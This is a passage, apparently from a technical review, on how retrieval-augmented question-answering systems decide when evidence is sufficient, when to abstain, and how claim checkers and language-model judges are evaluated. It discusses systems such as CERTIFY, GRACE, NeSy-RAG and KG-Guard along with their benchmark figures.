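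Chen and colleagues proposed a separate program that scores the evidence before it reaches the language model. It combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and how a small language model represents the passages when it processes them together. Given one sufficient and one insufficient case, the program scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time. But when it was used with the 12 models, it only reduced the share of insufficient cases they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, and the share of sufficient cases they answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

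### Checking each required fact

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, check each fact the answer needs instead of making an overall judgement. Suppose a user asks their system, CERTIFY, whether Ines Falk's *Salt Road* or her *The Glass Ferry* came out first.

1. A language model that sees only the question splits it into requirements. Here it needs to look up two release dates and then pick the earlier one.
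2. CERTIFY searches for each date separately. It retrieves up to 20 passages per lookup, in three rounds, and stops after the first round in which a passage states an answer. If a lookup depends on an earlier one, CERTIFY fills in the earlier answer before searching.
3. A language model reads one passage and one requirement at a time. If the passage states the answer, CERTIFY links it to the requirement.
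4. CERTIFY checks that the linked passage concerns the right entity. It accepts the link if every word of the passage's title occurs in the requirement. If no passage for a lookup meets this test, it asks the language model whether the passage gives the answer for exactly the entity named.
5. A fixed procedure works out what follows from the accepted links. If it reaches the answer, CERTIFY removes every passage that the derivation can do without, and the language model answers from the rest. Otherwise CERTIFY abstains and names the requirement that it could not meet.

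The comparison works as a rule with two conditions:

*Salt Road* came out in 1994 **and** *The Glass Ferry* came out in 2001 → *Salt Road* came out first

If the search finds the other film's 1994 release date but only an undated review of *The Glass Ferry*, the rule's conditions aren't met, so CERTIFY abstains and reports that the second release date is missing. A model that assesses the passages as a whole might accept them because they mention both films and include one of the dates.

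Many systems store only pairwise links, such as a link from each date to the answer. Those links are the same whether the answer needs both dates or just one. Zhang and Sun prove that a rule that uses only pairwise links must make the same decision in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them whenever the correct decisions differ.

In a real example, the question was which film's director was born later, *Je Fais Le Mort* or *Red Roses, Red Lips, Red Wine*. Answering it takes four lookups (two directors and two birth dates) and a comparison. CERTIFY found that Jean-Paul Salomé was born in 1960 and Paul Martin in 1899, so it answered *Je Fais Le Mort*. When the researchers removed the evidence for Salomé's birth date, CERTIFY abstained and asked when he was born, while three competing systems still gave an answer.

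### The guarantee and its three conditions

Zhang and Sun's guarantee has three conditions:

- **Evidence retrieved:** the search finds the passages that state each required fact.
- **Requirements correct:** CERTIFY has split the question into the right facts and combines them in the right way.
- **Links correct:** CERTIFY links a passage to a requirement exactly when the passage states the answer to it.

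If all three conditions hold, every answer has passages that state all the required facts, and CERTIFY never abstains for lack of evidence, though it can still abstain if a correct link fails the entity check. Failed retrieval causes unnecessary abstentions, and wrong requirements or links can cause unsupported answers.

The proof resembles the soundness proof for knowledge graphs. The conditions cover the reading of the source and the question, as well as the inference, but not whether the source is true. Zhang and Sun say that the certificate doesn't show that an answer is correct.

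The title test in step 4 ignores any text in parentheses, which Wikipedia uses to distinguish entities with the same name. A page titled "The Glass Ferry (1962 film)" would therefore pass a test meant for Falk's 2001 film.

### Unanswerable twins

As with knowledge graphs, researchers test abstention by removing evidence. A right answer alone doesn't show that a model used the evidence. *SELD* (2026) compared models' answers to MuSiQue questions when they had complete evidence and when they had the test set's unanswerable version of that evidence. Models answered some questions correctly with the complete evidence and still gave a usable answer with the unanswerable version. For 18.3% to 22.4% of these questions, they gave the same right answer both times.

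An unanswerable twin keeps the original question but lacks the evidence needed to answer it. Removing that evidence can leave clues unrelated to meaning. Chen and colleagues found that, on one test set, counting the passages was enough to pick the version with sufficient evidence with 89.1% accuracy. On another set, where they replaced a passage instead of deleting it, a simple measure of shared words reached 94.1%. A system could therefore score well on such tests without judging the evidence.

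Zhang and Sun built their twins from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, two datasets whose questions each need several facts from Wikipedia. They deleted the passages for one or more required facts from the collection, then searched the rest for other passages stating those facts and deleted them too. They dropped a question if too many such passages turned up, or if either of two language models could answer it from memory.

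The researchers deleted passages from the collection rather than from the search results, so the system still received a full set of results, and length alone could not distinguish originals from twins. The words that passages share with the question might still help distinguish them, since the passages that replace the deleted ones may match the question less closely.

The tests used the language model Qwen3-8B and gave these results:

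| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of originals and twins | 427 | 661 |
| Originals answered correctly | 65.6% | 28.4% |
| Twins answered | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| Decision accuracy | 78.7% | 60.4% |

Decision accuracy is the percentage of cases in which a program answers an original correctly or abstains on a twin. For 2WikiMultiHopQA, it is (65.6 + 91.8)/2 = 78.7%. For MuSiQue, it is 60.4%, which is 10.4 points above the 50% that a program would score by always abstaining.

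Each test set had 800 answerable questions, including some that models could answer from memory. Of the answers CERTIFY certified on these questions, 85.8% were right on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 74.5% on MuSiQue. The rest were wrong even though the documents contained the evidence.

The error rate is higher when some questions have no answer. On the 2WikiMultiHopQA pairs, CERTIFY answered 44.3% of all questions, and correct answers to originals made up 32.8% of all questions. If every answer to a twin counts as an error, its selective risk (the share of its answers that were wrong) was about 26%. The same calculation gives about 38% for MuSiQue.

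Zhang and Sun compared CERTIFY with 11 systems in their standard form, and none matched its decision accuracy. Nine of the 11 scored below 50 on both 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, so they would have done better by never answering. Search-R1, a language model trained to search, answered 90.4% of the twins on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 81.5% on MuSiQue.

These comparisons assume that half of all questions are unanswerable. On MuSiQue, Search-R1 answered 45.7% of the paired originals correctly and CERTIFY answered 28.4%, so CERTIFY does better overall only if at least 19% of the questions are unanswerable. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 1% is enough.

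### How often the conditions held

The search retrieved all the annotated evidence for 95.1% of questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 52.8% on MuSiQue, which explains much of the difference in coverage. Even when all the evidence was retrieved, CERTIFY issued a certificate for only 88.0% of questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 62.1% on MuSiQue. MuSiQue's facts often appear on pages whose titles name neither the subject nor the answer, so the title test cannot accept them.

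Zhang and Sun had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade up to 150 links of each kind. Of the links that passed the title test, 96.7% were correct on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 84.7% on MuSiQue. Only 20.0% of the links that CERTIFY's entity check rejected on 2WikiMultiHopQA were correct.

An answer can depend on several links, and a single incorrect link invalidates its certificate. Gemini found at least one incorrect link behind 14% of the certified answers to original questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 31% on MuSiQue. For the twins that CERTIFY answered, the figures were 77% and 52%. A typical incorrect link connects a requirement to a passage about a related entity. In the Halden example, CERTIFY might take the town from a page about a different museum with a similar name.

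Gemini may have been too strict. One of the authors graded 135 links without seeing its verdicts and agreed with Gemini on 85.2% of them. In most of the disagreements, Gemini rejected a link that the author accepted. The author judged half of the rejected links in this sample correct, so the entity check may reduce coverage by more than the 20.0% suggests.

Some of CERTIFY's answers to twins were not errors, because a remaining passage still stated the deleted fact. An audit using Gemini estimated the share of such twins at 2.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4.6% on MuSiQue.

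The evidence on whether the requirements were correct is only indirect. An earlier version of CERTIFY's decision rule did no better with the requirements that came with the test sets than with CERTIFY's own, so splitting the question doesn't seem to be the main source of error on these sets. However, their questions were built from separate facts, so questions from ordinary users may be harder to split.

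### Searching 21 million passages

The collections in these tests contain 6,119 and 11,656 passages. Zhang and Sun also ran CERTIFY on 21 million passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which has many more similar names. They report decision accuracy for the pairs whose original evidence they could find in that copy. They also added a third test set, HotpotQA.

| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
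| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 113 | 309 | 251 |
| Without the entity check | 50.4% | 45.8% | 49.8% |
| With the entity check | 63.7% | 50.0% | 58.6% |

Without the entity check, CERTIFY did no better than a program that always abstains. The check clearly helped on all three sets, but on MuSiQue it only brought CERTIFY level with that program. Here the check used the title test alone, because the language model let through too many passages about entities with similar names. Between 74.0% and 79.3% of the links that passed were correct, compared with 44.7% to 54.0% of those that failed, so at this scale the test rejected about as many correct links as incorrect ones.

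The twins are also less reliable in such a large collection. The researchers deleted every passage in the top 50 search results that stated the fact, but for at least 52.1% of all MuSiQue twins, another passage elsewhere in the collection still stated it. Excluding those twins raised decision accuracy on MuSiQue only to 52.2%.

### What produces the gain

CERTIFY's last step doesn't use a language model, but its earlier steps call one many times. It made 17 calls per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 22 on MuSiQue, compared with 4 for Search-R1 and 1 for an ordinary search followed by an answer. Most of these calls link passages to requirements. A version that retrieved only five passages for each requirement linked fewer passages and decided about as accurately.

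To find out which parts of the system matter, Zhang and Sun kept the evidence fixed and changed what decides whether to answer.

| What decides | Evidence it reads | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERTIFY's fixed procedure | Its accepted links | 78.7% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | CERTIFY's accepted links | 75.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | All of CERTIFY's passages and its list of requirements | 52.9% | 49.2% |
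| Gemini 2.5 Flash | All of CERTIFY's passages | 69.7% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Search-R1's passages | 78.0% | 62.1% |

Qwen3-8B decided nearly as well as the fixed procedure when it was given the accepted links, but did about as well as always abstaining when it was given the raw passages and the list of requirements. Most of the benefit therefore comes from matching each passage to a specific fact rather than from the logic that follows.

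A strong model can get similar results without using the links. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the passages that Search-R1 had found as a whole, and keeping only the Search-R1 answers that Gemini approved gave results statistically indistinguishable from CERTIFY's. CERTIFY has the advantage that it needs only a small model and can show its derivation.

The short list of passages also improved the answers. On questions that CERTIFY answered, the same language model was right 80.0% of the time when it worked from the certificate and 56.7% when it read everything the search had found. When CERTIFY abstained on a twin and Zhang and Sun could trace the deleted fact, it named that fact as missing 87.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a random choice among the requirements.

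The fixed procedure matters more when there are several ways to reach an answer than on ordinary chains of lookups, where it only checks that every lookup has an accepted link. On ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles with exact facts and rules, the procedure found every provable answer, while a method that committed to one rule for each step before reading the facts missed 20.6% of them.

### Training a model to abstain

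CERTIFY works with an unmodified language model. The alternative is to train the model, which can easily go wrong. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, 400 of which had their answers replaced with "I don't know". After training, the model abstained on about 2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 11.8%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. The results were similar whether the 400 examples were chosen at random or because they had insufficient evidence.

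In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and a program scores them. They ran several search programs on each question and made half of the resulting examples unanswerable by replacing the supporting passages with the same number of distracting ones. The same question could appear with its evidence in one example and without it in another.

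The model must either quote its evidence before answering or declare that the evidence is insufficient. In the second case it may add an answer from memory, so GRACE can "abstain" and still give an answer with a warning attached. The scoring works in stages:

| Response | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong decision about the evidence | 0.5 |
| Correctly declares the evidence insufficient | 1.5 |
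| Correctly decides to answer | 1.5, plus points for the quoted evidence and the answer |

The extra points depend on how closely the wording matches the reference evidence and answer. An answer from memory earns nothing, even if it is right.

Chen and colleagues object that this general kind of training teaches a model to identify questions it can already answer, not whether the passages are sufficient. This is a good objection to rewards that depend only on the answer, but it seems weaker against GRACE, whose reward for the decision to answer or abstain depends on the passages the model is given.

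The researchers tested GRACE on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. They counted a question as unanswerable if the search missed the annotated evidence.

| | QASPER: answerable, right | QASPER: unanswerable, declined | HotpotQA: answerable, right | HotpotQA: unanswerable, declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, instructions only | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
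| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, TrustAlign | 36.8% | 61.0% | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARENA | 73.5% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 38.7% |

TrustAlign and ARENA are earlier training methods. On HotpotQA, a model trained with TrustAlign declined to answer almost every question. ARENA doesn't reward abstention, and its model answered most of the unanswerable questions. GRACE kept both kinds of error lower. On HotpotQA, however, its gain over plain instructions was small, and the model still failed to flag a third of the unanswerable questions.

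The results also depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B declined 89.2% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions when given only instructions, but just 44.6% after training with GRACE. Before this training, it was too cautious and answered only 27.4% of the answerable questions correctly, so training moved it from declining too often toward answering too often. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once and don't know how much the figures would vary between runs. Their method also needs someone to mark the supporting sentences for every training question.

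### Removing one step at a time

Removing a safeguard is a cleaner way to measure what it contributes. *Knowing When Not to Answer* does this for a system that splits scientific claims and questions into conditions. The tests used SciFact, where the task is to decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, and PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical abstracts.

The SciFact results can't show much. Without the checking step, the system labels every claim "not enough information" and scored 100%, so that must have been the correct label for every claim. The version that could not abstain had to support or refute each claim, so it scored 0%. The complete system's accuracy of about 40% is the share of claims for which it reported too little evidence. The researchers acknowledge that some of these results are degenerate and treat them as a diagnosis, not a comparison.

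PubMedQA is more informative. These are the results with GPT-5.2 as the language model:

| | Accuracy when answering everything | Error rate at 80% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete system | 35.0% | 65.6% |
| Without splitting | 55.0% | 47.2% |
| Without checking | 17.5% | 66.0% |
| Without abstention | 34.0% | 71.7% |

Removing the checking step halved accuracy, but removing the splitting step improved it. The paper's explanation is that a system that doesn't split is more cautious and abstains sooner. That can't fully explain the improvement, because accuracy also rose when the system had to answer every question. The effect of abstention is also uncertain. With Mistral Large, the other model tested, the error rate at 80% coverage was 66.3% with or without abstention.

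Two design choices may have hurt the complete system. On PubMedQA, it answers "yes" if the evidence supports a single critical condition and contradicts none, even if the other conditions have no support. Its confidence comes from the critical condition with the clearest evidence, so it can be high even when several others are unsupported. CERTIFY, by contrast, requires every fact in the derivation to have an accepted link, which is the purpose of splitting a question.

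### When the missing fact is about the user

Sometimes the documents are complete, but the question leaves out facts needed to answer it. For example, a government website may explain who can claim a benefit, but whether a particular person can claim it depends on facts that only they know. In *NeSy-RAG*, Gann and Gertz (2026) built a system that asks for those facts.

It has a language model turn each passage into a short program in Prolog, a language for writing logical rules. One passage reads, in essence, that people who don't claim marriage allowance, and who were born before 6 April 1935 or have a partner who was, may be able to claim married couple's allowance. The program gets one rule with two conditions, both about the user:

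does not claim marriage allowance **and** self or partner born before 6 April 1935 → could claim married couple's allowance

When a user asks whether they could claim, the system runs the rule and asks about each condition as it comes up. If the user doesn't know an answer, the system tries both "true" and "false". It answers if the result is the same either way, and otherwise reports that it needs more information. For example, if a user doesn't claim marriage allowance and doesn't know their partner's date of birth, the rule gives "yes" for one date and "no" for another, so the system abstains. Each step of the reasoning can be traced to the passage the rule is based on.

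Gann and Gertz tested NeSy-RAG on 8,276 examples from ShARC, a set of questions about government rules, with a second language model playing the user. The possible outputs were "yes", "no", "more information needed" and "irrelevant". NeSy-RAG was right on 61.1%, compared with 42.8% for the same language model without Prolog. A program that was trained specifically on ShARC and received the user's information at the start reached 77.9%.

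The largest difference was in abstention. When essential information was missing and the simulated user couldn't supply it, NeSy-RAG detected this in 61% of cases, compared with 19% for the model without Prolog. NeSy-RAG still gave a definite "yes" or "no" in 32% of these cases. It also reported needing more information on 31% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes". Gann and Gertz attribute these errors to programs that include conditions the passage doesn't require.

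The example program shows that a translation can also add a rule the passage doesn't state. Under this rule, anyone who claims marriage allowance or fails the date condition is not eligible. The passage gives one way to qualify but doesn't rule out others. The language model added the rule because its instructions were to add the negated version of every rule.

Deleting that extra rule wouldn't solve the problem, because the system also answers "no" whenever it cannot derive "yes". This applies the closed-world assumption to a passage that nobody has declared complete. If another page describes a second way to qualify, an eligible user could receive a "no" with a trace back to a genuine passage.

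## Tests of the step that checks claims

A checker can accept a claim that the source doesn't support, which gives the user an unsupported answer, or reject a claim that the source does support, which causes a needless abstention.

### How a checker's errors reach the user

Suppose a language model makes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are unsupported. The checker accepts 10% of the unsupported claims and 90% of the rest.

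| | Accepted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 supported claims | 720 | 80 |
| 200 unsupported claims | 20 | 180 |

Of the 740 accepted claims, 20 are unsupported, or 2.7%. The price is that 80 of the 260 rejected claims (31%) had support.

In general, let *u* be the share of claims that are unsupported, *a* the share of those that the checker accepts, and *b* the share of supported claims that it accepts. Then

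unsupported share of accepted claims = *ua* / (*ua* + (1 − *u*)*b*)

With the same checker, the share of claims passing the check that are unsupported is 10% if half of all claims checked are unsupported and 31% if four in five are. A test of the checker alone therefore can't predict how many errors users will see, because that also depends on how often the language model makes unsupported claims.

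### Answers with several claims

Suppose the system gives an answer only if the checker accepts every claim in it. If 2.7% of accepted claims are unsupported and errors are independent, an accepted answer with five claims has about a 13% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.973⁵). With ten claims, the chance is about 24%. Needless abstentions increase faster with the number of claims. If the checker accepts 90% of supported claims, it accepts a fully supported answer with five claims only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

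The assumption of independence is often poor because claims in the same answer tend to rely on the same passages. A checker that misreads one confusing passage may wrongly accept every claim that depends on it. In the extreme case where an accepted answer's five claims are either all supported or all unsupported, only 2.7% of accepted answers contain an error, but every claim in those answers is unsupported. If no accepted answer has more than one unsupported claim, 5 × 2.7%, or 13.5%, of accepted answers contain an error.

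### Matching claims to a graph

The simplest checker looks for a matching triple. The lookup is exact, but a program must first convert a sentence such as "Torvik is home to the Halden Museum" into the right triple, and negation makes the conversion harder.

*Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026) compared learned alternatives on FactKG, a set of 108,675 claims about DBpedia, which is a graph extracted from Wikipedia. Each claim comes with all the triples one step away from the entities it mentions, and the checker has to answer "supported" or "refuted".

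| Checker | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, claims with negation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier using 29 features, such as the number of links | 66.5% | 41.1% |
| Graph network, which passes information along the links | 69.6% | 50.6% |
| BERT, a small language model that reads the triples as text | 92.7% | 91.7% |

The researchers attribute BERT's lead to its ability to compare each word of the claim with each word of the evidence. But BERT may not always be using the triple that decides whether the claim is supported. In a smaller experiment, they trained it on 9,645 claims with ten triples each. It reached 78.9% when GPT-4.1-mini had chosen the most relevant triples and 73.5% when the triples were chosen at random. Ten random triples out of an average of 58 will usually omit the deciding one, so BERT presumably learned much from the wording of the claims.

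Upadhyay and colleagues also gave 300 claims to GPT-4.1-mini, with and without the triples. It was right on 74.7% from memory and 84.0% with the triples, which corrected 49 errors but introduced 21. With the triples, it accepted 6% of the refuted claims but rejected 30% of the supported ones. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that absence is easier to detect than presence. The lack of a "not enough information" option may also contribute, because a model that finds no matching triple is then likely to answer "refuted". Every response cited triples, which they take as evidence that the model used them, but they haven't checked whether the cited triples justify the verdicts.

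### Classifiers and language models that read passages

For documents, the checker can be an entailment classifier, a model trained to judge whether a passage implies a claim. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) give an example where the passage puts the boiling point of water at 212°F and the claim puts it at 100°C. MiniCheck, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, rejected the claim. Their own model, which has 1 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning first, correctly accepted it. But the reasoning included the false statement that 100°C equals 100°F, so a correct verdict doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

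They sorted the small model's errors by type and found that these depended on the subject:

- **General claims:** The most common error was to trust word overlap, which affected 5.3% of all examples. The model accepted a claim about a football manager's complaint over a free kick because its phrases matched the passage.
- **Scientific claims:** Excessive caution caused 41% of the errors. The model rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the passage didn't give the number of genomes.
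- **Mathematical claims:** Failed arithmetic caused 43% of the errors.

A checker that relies on word overlap accepts some unsupported claims, and a stricter one rejects some supported claims, so a threshold tuned on news articles may be wrong for medical abstracts.

Rao and Callison-Burch also used GPT-4o-mini's written reasoning to examine what nine common test sets require. Most examples required only finding a matching stretch of text. But this analysis excluded the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, and these probably included many of the harder ones.

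In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on sentences from machine-written summaries. They report how many unsupported sentences each checker caught, and the average of its accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on unsupported ones. These two figures determine both error rates. The last column applies the formula above to a system in which 20% of claims are unsupported before checking.

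| Checker | Unsupported sentences accepted | Supported sentences rejected | Unsupported share of accepted claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 with web pages | 28.0% | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 6.1% | 8.6% |
| Lynx 70B | 61.3% | 6.5% | 14.1% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 74.3% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.7% | 0.5% | 16.5% |

Lynx and MiniCheck are trained classifiers, and the others are general language models working from instructions. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. GPT-5 used the web pages that the human annotators had collected, an advantage it wouldn't have in ordinary use.

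Given web pages, GPT-5 also labeled whether the document stated each sentence explicitly or only implied it. A system could let through fewer unsupported sentences by accepting only the most clearly supported ones. It could keep over 60% of all sentences, and fewer than 4% of those kept would be unsupported.

### KG-Guard

Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *KG-Guard*, built a checker for systems in which a language model picks its answers from part of a knowledge graph. It works like this:

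1. KG-Guard represents the name of every entity and relation as a list of numbers that captures its meaning. It marks the entities that the question mentions and those that the model gave as answers.
2. It adds a node for the question and links it to the entities that the question mentions.
3. A network repeatedly passes information along the links, so the numbers for each answer come to reflect its surroundings in the graph.
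4. A small classifier combines these numbers with the question and estimates the probability that the answer is wrong.

KG-Guard is trained to treat an answer as wrong if it isn't among the reference answers, so it learns to predict whether an answer is correct rather than whether the graph supports it. It might flag an answer that a support check would pass, such as one that the graph supports but that belongs to a different question.

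On WebQuestionsSP, KG-Guard scored 82.0 on F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers it catches. GPT-5-mini, used as a judge, scored 59.2. Flagging every answer would score 65.9, so F1 is a poor guide here. GPT-5-mini caught 45% of the wrong answers and rejected about 8% of the right ones, so the share of wrong answers falls only from 49% overall to 36% among those it accepts.

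On two other test sets, KG-Guard scored 87.4 and 84.3, only slightly above the 83.5 for flagging every answer. It did better at ranking wrong answers above right ones, scoring 94.2 and 90.0, compared with about 72 for a checker that can't tell them apart. When Sawczyn and colleagues sent its flags back to the language model for another attempt, the share of WebQuestionsSP questions with exactly the right set of answers rose from 42.8% to 60.4%. They train a separate KG-Guard for each combination of search method and language model, and it doesn't assess abstentions.

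### Translating claims into logic

Another kind of checker translates the source and the claim into formulas, and a solver tests whether the claim follows. Suppose the Halden Museum lets children under 12 in free unless they come with a school group, and a language model claims that every ten-year-old gets in free. The rule becomes

under 12 **and** not with a school group → free entry

The solver finds a case that satisfies the rule but not the claim, so it rejects the claim. In that case, a ten-year-old has to pay because she came with her school. If the translation drops the exception for school visits, the solver accepts the claim. The extra conditions in Gann and Gertz's Prolog programs were translation errors of this sort.

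A system can translate each sentence several times and continue only if the solver finds the versions equivalent. If each translation has a 10% chance of dropping an exception stated in the sentence, three independent translations have a 0.1% chance of all dropping it. However, translations by the same model are unlikely to be independent.

A developer's "soundness" percentage for the whole process is a measurement on test cases, unlike Wang and Wu's theorem. It also needs a definition, because "soundness" could mean the share of unsupported claims that the checker rejects (90% in the first example) or the share of accepted claims that are supported (97.3%).

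### Wrong verdicts with complete evidence

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced 293 claims through a fact-checking system to find where it went wrong. A language model with 9 billion parameters judged whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. In the main test, the sources were almost entirely evidence that human annotators had selected, so it was easy to find. The system still got 78 claims wrong, including 56 for which the model was given the complete evidence.

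Some errors came from rules meant to prevent them. A program checked each of the judge's replies and changed the verdict to "not enough information" if the reply broke a rule. One claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The judge's reasoning was correct that the evidence refuted this, but the verdict it entered was "supported". The program found no passage that backed that verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

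The rules changed 24 verdicts:

| Rule | Right verdicts removed | Wrong verdicts removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A passage must point the same way as the verdict | 3 | 6 |
| For reported statements, the passages must show who said what, and when | 7 | 3 |
| A verdict of "conflicting evidence" needs passages on both sides | 0 | 5 |

Only five of the 14 wrong verdicts became right, because "not enough information" was the correct label for just those five claims. The rules therefore lowered accuracy, with ten right verdicts lost and five gained. For a system that abstains, though, replacing any wrong verdict with an abstention is an improvement. On the scale where a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention 0, the first rule raises the score if an error loses more than half a point, and the second if it loses more than 2.3 points.

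The second rule could also be much better. It applied to any claim with a reporting verb, and the program mistook the noun "states" for a reporting verb in "35% of revenue goes to states". The first rule wastes information, since the judge's assessments of the passages supported the right verdict in all five cases like the Labor Day one.

When Pavlíček and colleagues let the system search all of Wikipedia, the judge instead tended to give verdicts on claims labeled "not enough information". It handled only 14 of these 65 claims correctly, compared with 49 when it used the small sources, and declared nearly all the others supported or refuted. Related passages may have misled it, but the researchers didn't check whether those passages justified its verdicts.

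The judge also changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims when it received identical requests a second time, with settings meant to remove randomness. The researchers had used all these claims while developing the system, so they call their findings on the rules exploratory.

### Checking the graph's own facts

A checker can also test whether the source is true. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) introduced FactCheck, which tests whether language models can tell if 13,530 facts from knowledge graphs are correct. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered from memory or with web pages, and the researchers excluded pages from the graphs' own sources, such as Wikipedia. The table gives the range of F1 scores (1 is perfect) for detecting false facts.

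| Set of facts | Share that are true | From memory | With web pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FactBench | 54% | 0.70–0.76 | 0.80–0.90 |
| DBpedia | 85% | 0.20–0.37 | 0.33–0.39 |
| YAGO | 99% | 0.01–0.03 | 0.02–0.03 |

The poor YAGO scores mostly reflect how rare false facts are in the dataset. Only about 14 of its 1,386 facts are false. A checker that caught all 14 and wrongly flagged just 5% of the true facts would flag about 83 facts, 69 of which would be true. The same problem arises when checking any well-kept graph this way.

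Another reason FactBench may be easier is that its false facts are altered versions of true ones. Some labels may be out of date, since the DBpedia facts come from a 2015 version of the graph.

### Uncertain labels

All these error rates assume that the test's labels are correct. Many tests have one human label for a whole summary, which should count as supported only if every sentence is. But people seem to pass a summary when most of it is right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge each sentence separately in four test sets. In two of the sets, the human labels matched the average of the sentence verdicts better than they matched the every-sentence rule for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five.

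The researchers then looked at summaries that people had labeled supported but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. A person reviewed 78 such sentences and found 61 unsupported. Labeling errors like these make strict checkers look less accurate than they are. If 10% of the summaries labeled "supported" contain an unsupported sentence, a perfect checker will appear to wrongly reject 10% of supported summaries. Labels for single sentences are less prone to this problem, but the researchers found a similar pattern among the separate claims within a sentence.

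In other cases, careful people can disagree about what counts as support. One document in Ding and colleagues' test says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. The document supports this only for readers who know that the winner gets a green jacket. About 9% of the 2,044 sentences needed such outside knowledge, and about 15% were plainly unsupported. Counting the first group as unsupported raises the share of unsupported sentences from about 15% to about 24%. Ding and colleagues excluded the sentences that needed outside knowledge from the error rates above.

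Test designers can avoid some of these problems by building examples whose labels they know in advance. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, start from triples that prove an answer, delete or replace some of them, and have a language model turn the rest into passages. Deleting one triple from a chain leaves passages that only partly support the answer. For example, a passage may say that Heath Ledger stars in *10 Things I Hate About You* but not that he plays Patrick. Without special training, all 25 automatic judges they tested were poor at recognizing partial support. After training on such examples, most of the language models scored above 90 out of 100 on every category, though this may be partly because they had become familiar with how the test was made.

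### A second model as judge

Using a second language model as the judge is inexpensive, and the best of these judges catch many more unsupported sentences than small classifiers do. The review by Zhang and colleagues also shows that models can find errors that human annotators missed. If the judge sees only the claim and the passage, the first model's reasoning can't affect its verdict.

A model used as a judge may miss the same errors as the first model. If it learned about green jackets in training, it may accept the claim about Nicklaus even though the passage doesn't explain what the jackets mean. Ding and colleagues found that models usually labeled such sentences as supported. Judges' labels also differ from one another and from people's labels, as the audits of CERTIFY's links and TGComplete's added triples showed.

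Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If two judges each accept 10% of unsupported claims, both will accept 1% of those claims if their errors are independent and 10% if their errors are the same. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same evidence for 215 claims that had a definite label. At least seven of the models abstained on 26 of the claims. Independent abstentions at each model's overall rate would produce fewer than one such claim on average. The researchers didn't check the evidence in this test, so it may have been weak for some claims, but the models clearly didn't abstain independently.

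Voting in FactCheck made performance steadier but rarely beat the best single model. The four open models split evenly on only 6% to 9% of facts when given web pages, compared with 14% to 26% when relying on memory. Shami and colleagues caution that the models may agree more because they read the same pages, in which case an error on those pages could make all four wrong.

Developers therefore need to measure a judge on hand-labeled claims from their own system, and a precise measurement takes many labels. If a judge accepts 10 of 100 unsupported claims, its true acceptance rate for such claims could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. In the example at the start of this section, between 1.4% and 4.8% of accepted claims would then be unsupported, and finding 100 unsupported claims would mean labeling about 500 claims.

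## Experiments with false or conflicting sources

Even a judge that never misread a passage would accept false claims from a false source. To test how systems respond, researchers deliberately put false statements into sources and keep a record of the truth.

### Altering a correct passage

The usual method starts with a question and a passage that answers it correctly. A program replaces the answer in the passage with another of the same type, such as a person for a person or a year for a year. For example, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) changed the date of Mount Etna's last eruption from March 2017 to March 1997. The replacement breaks only the first of the four premises for a true answer, which is that the source is true.

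A perfect check for support has to accept a false answer if the source states it, just as it accepts an outdated one. Suppose a program edits an article about the Halden Museum, changing the town from Torvik to Brenvik. The edited article is identical to a correct article written if the museum were in Brenvik, so a checker that rejects "Brenvik" must be using other information, such as a memory of the museum or a second article.

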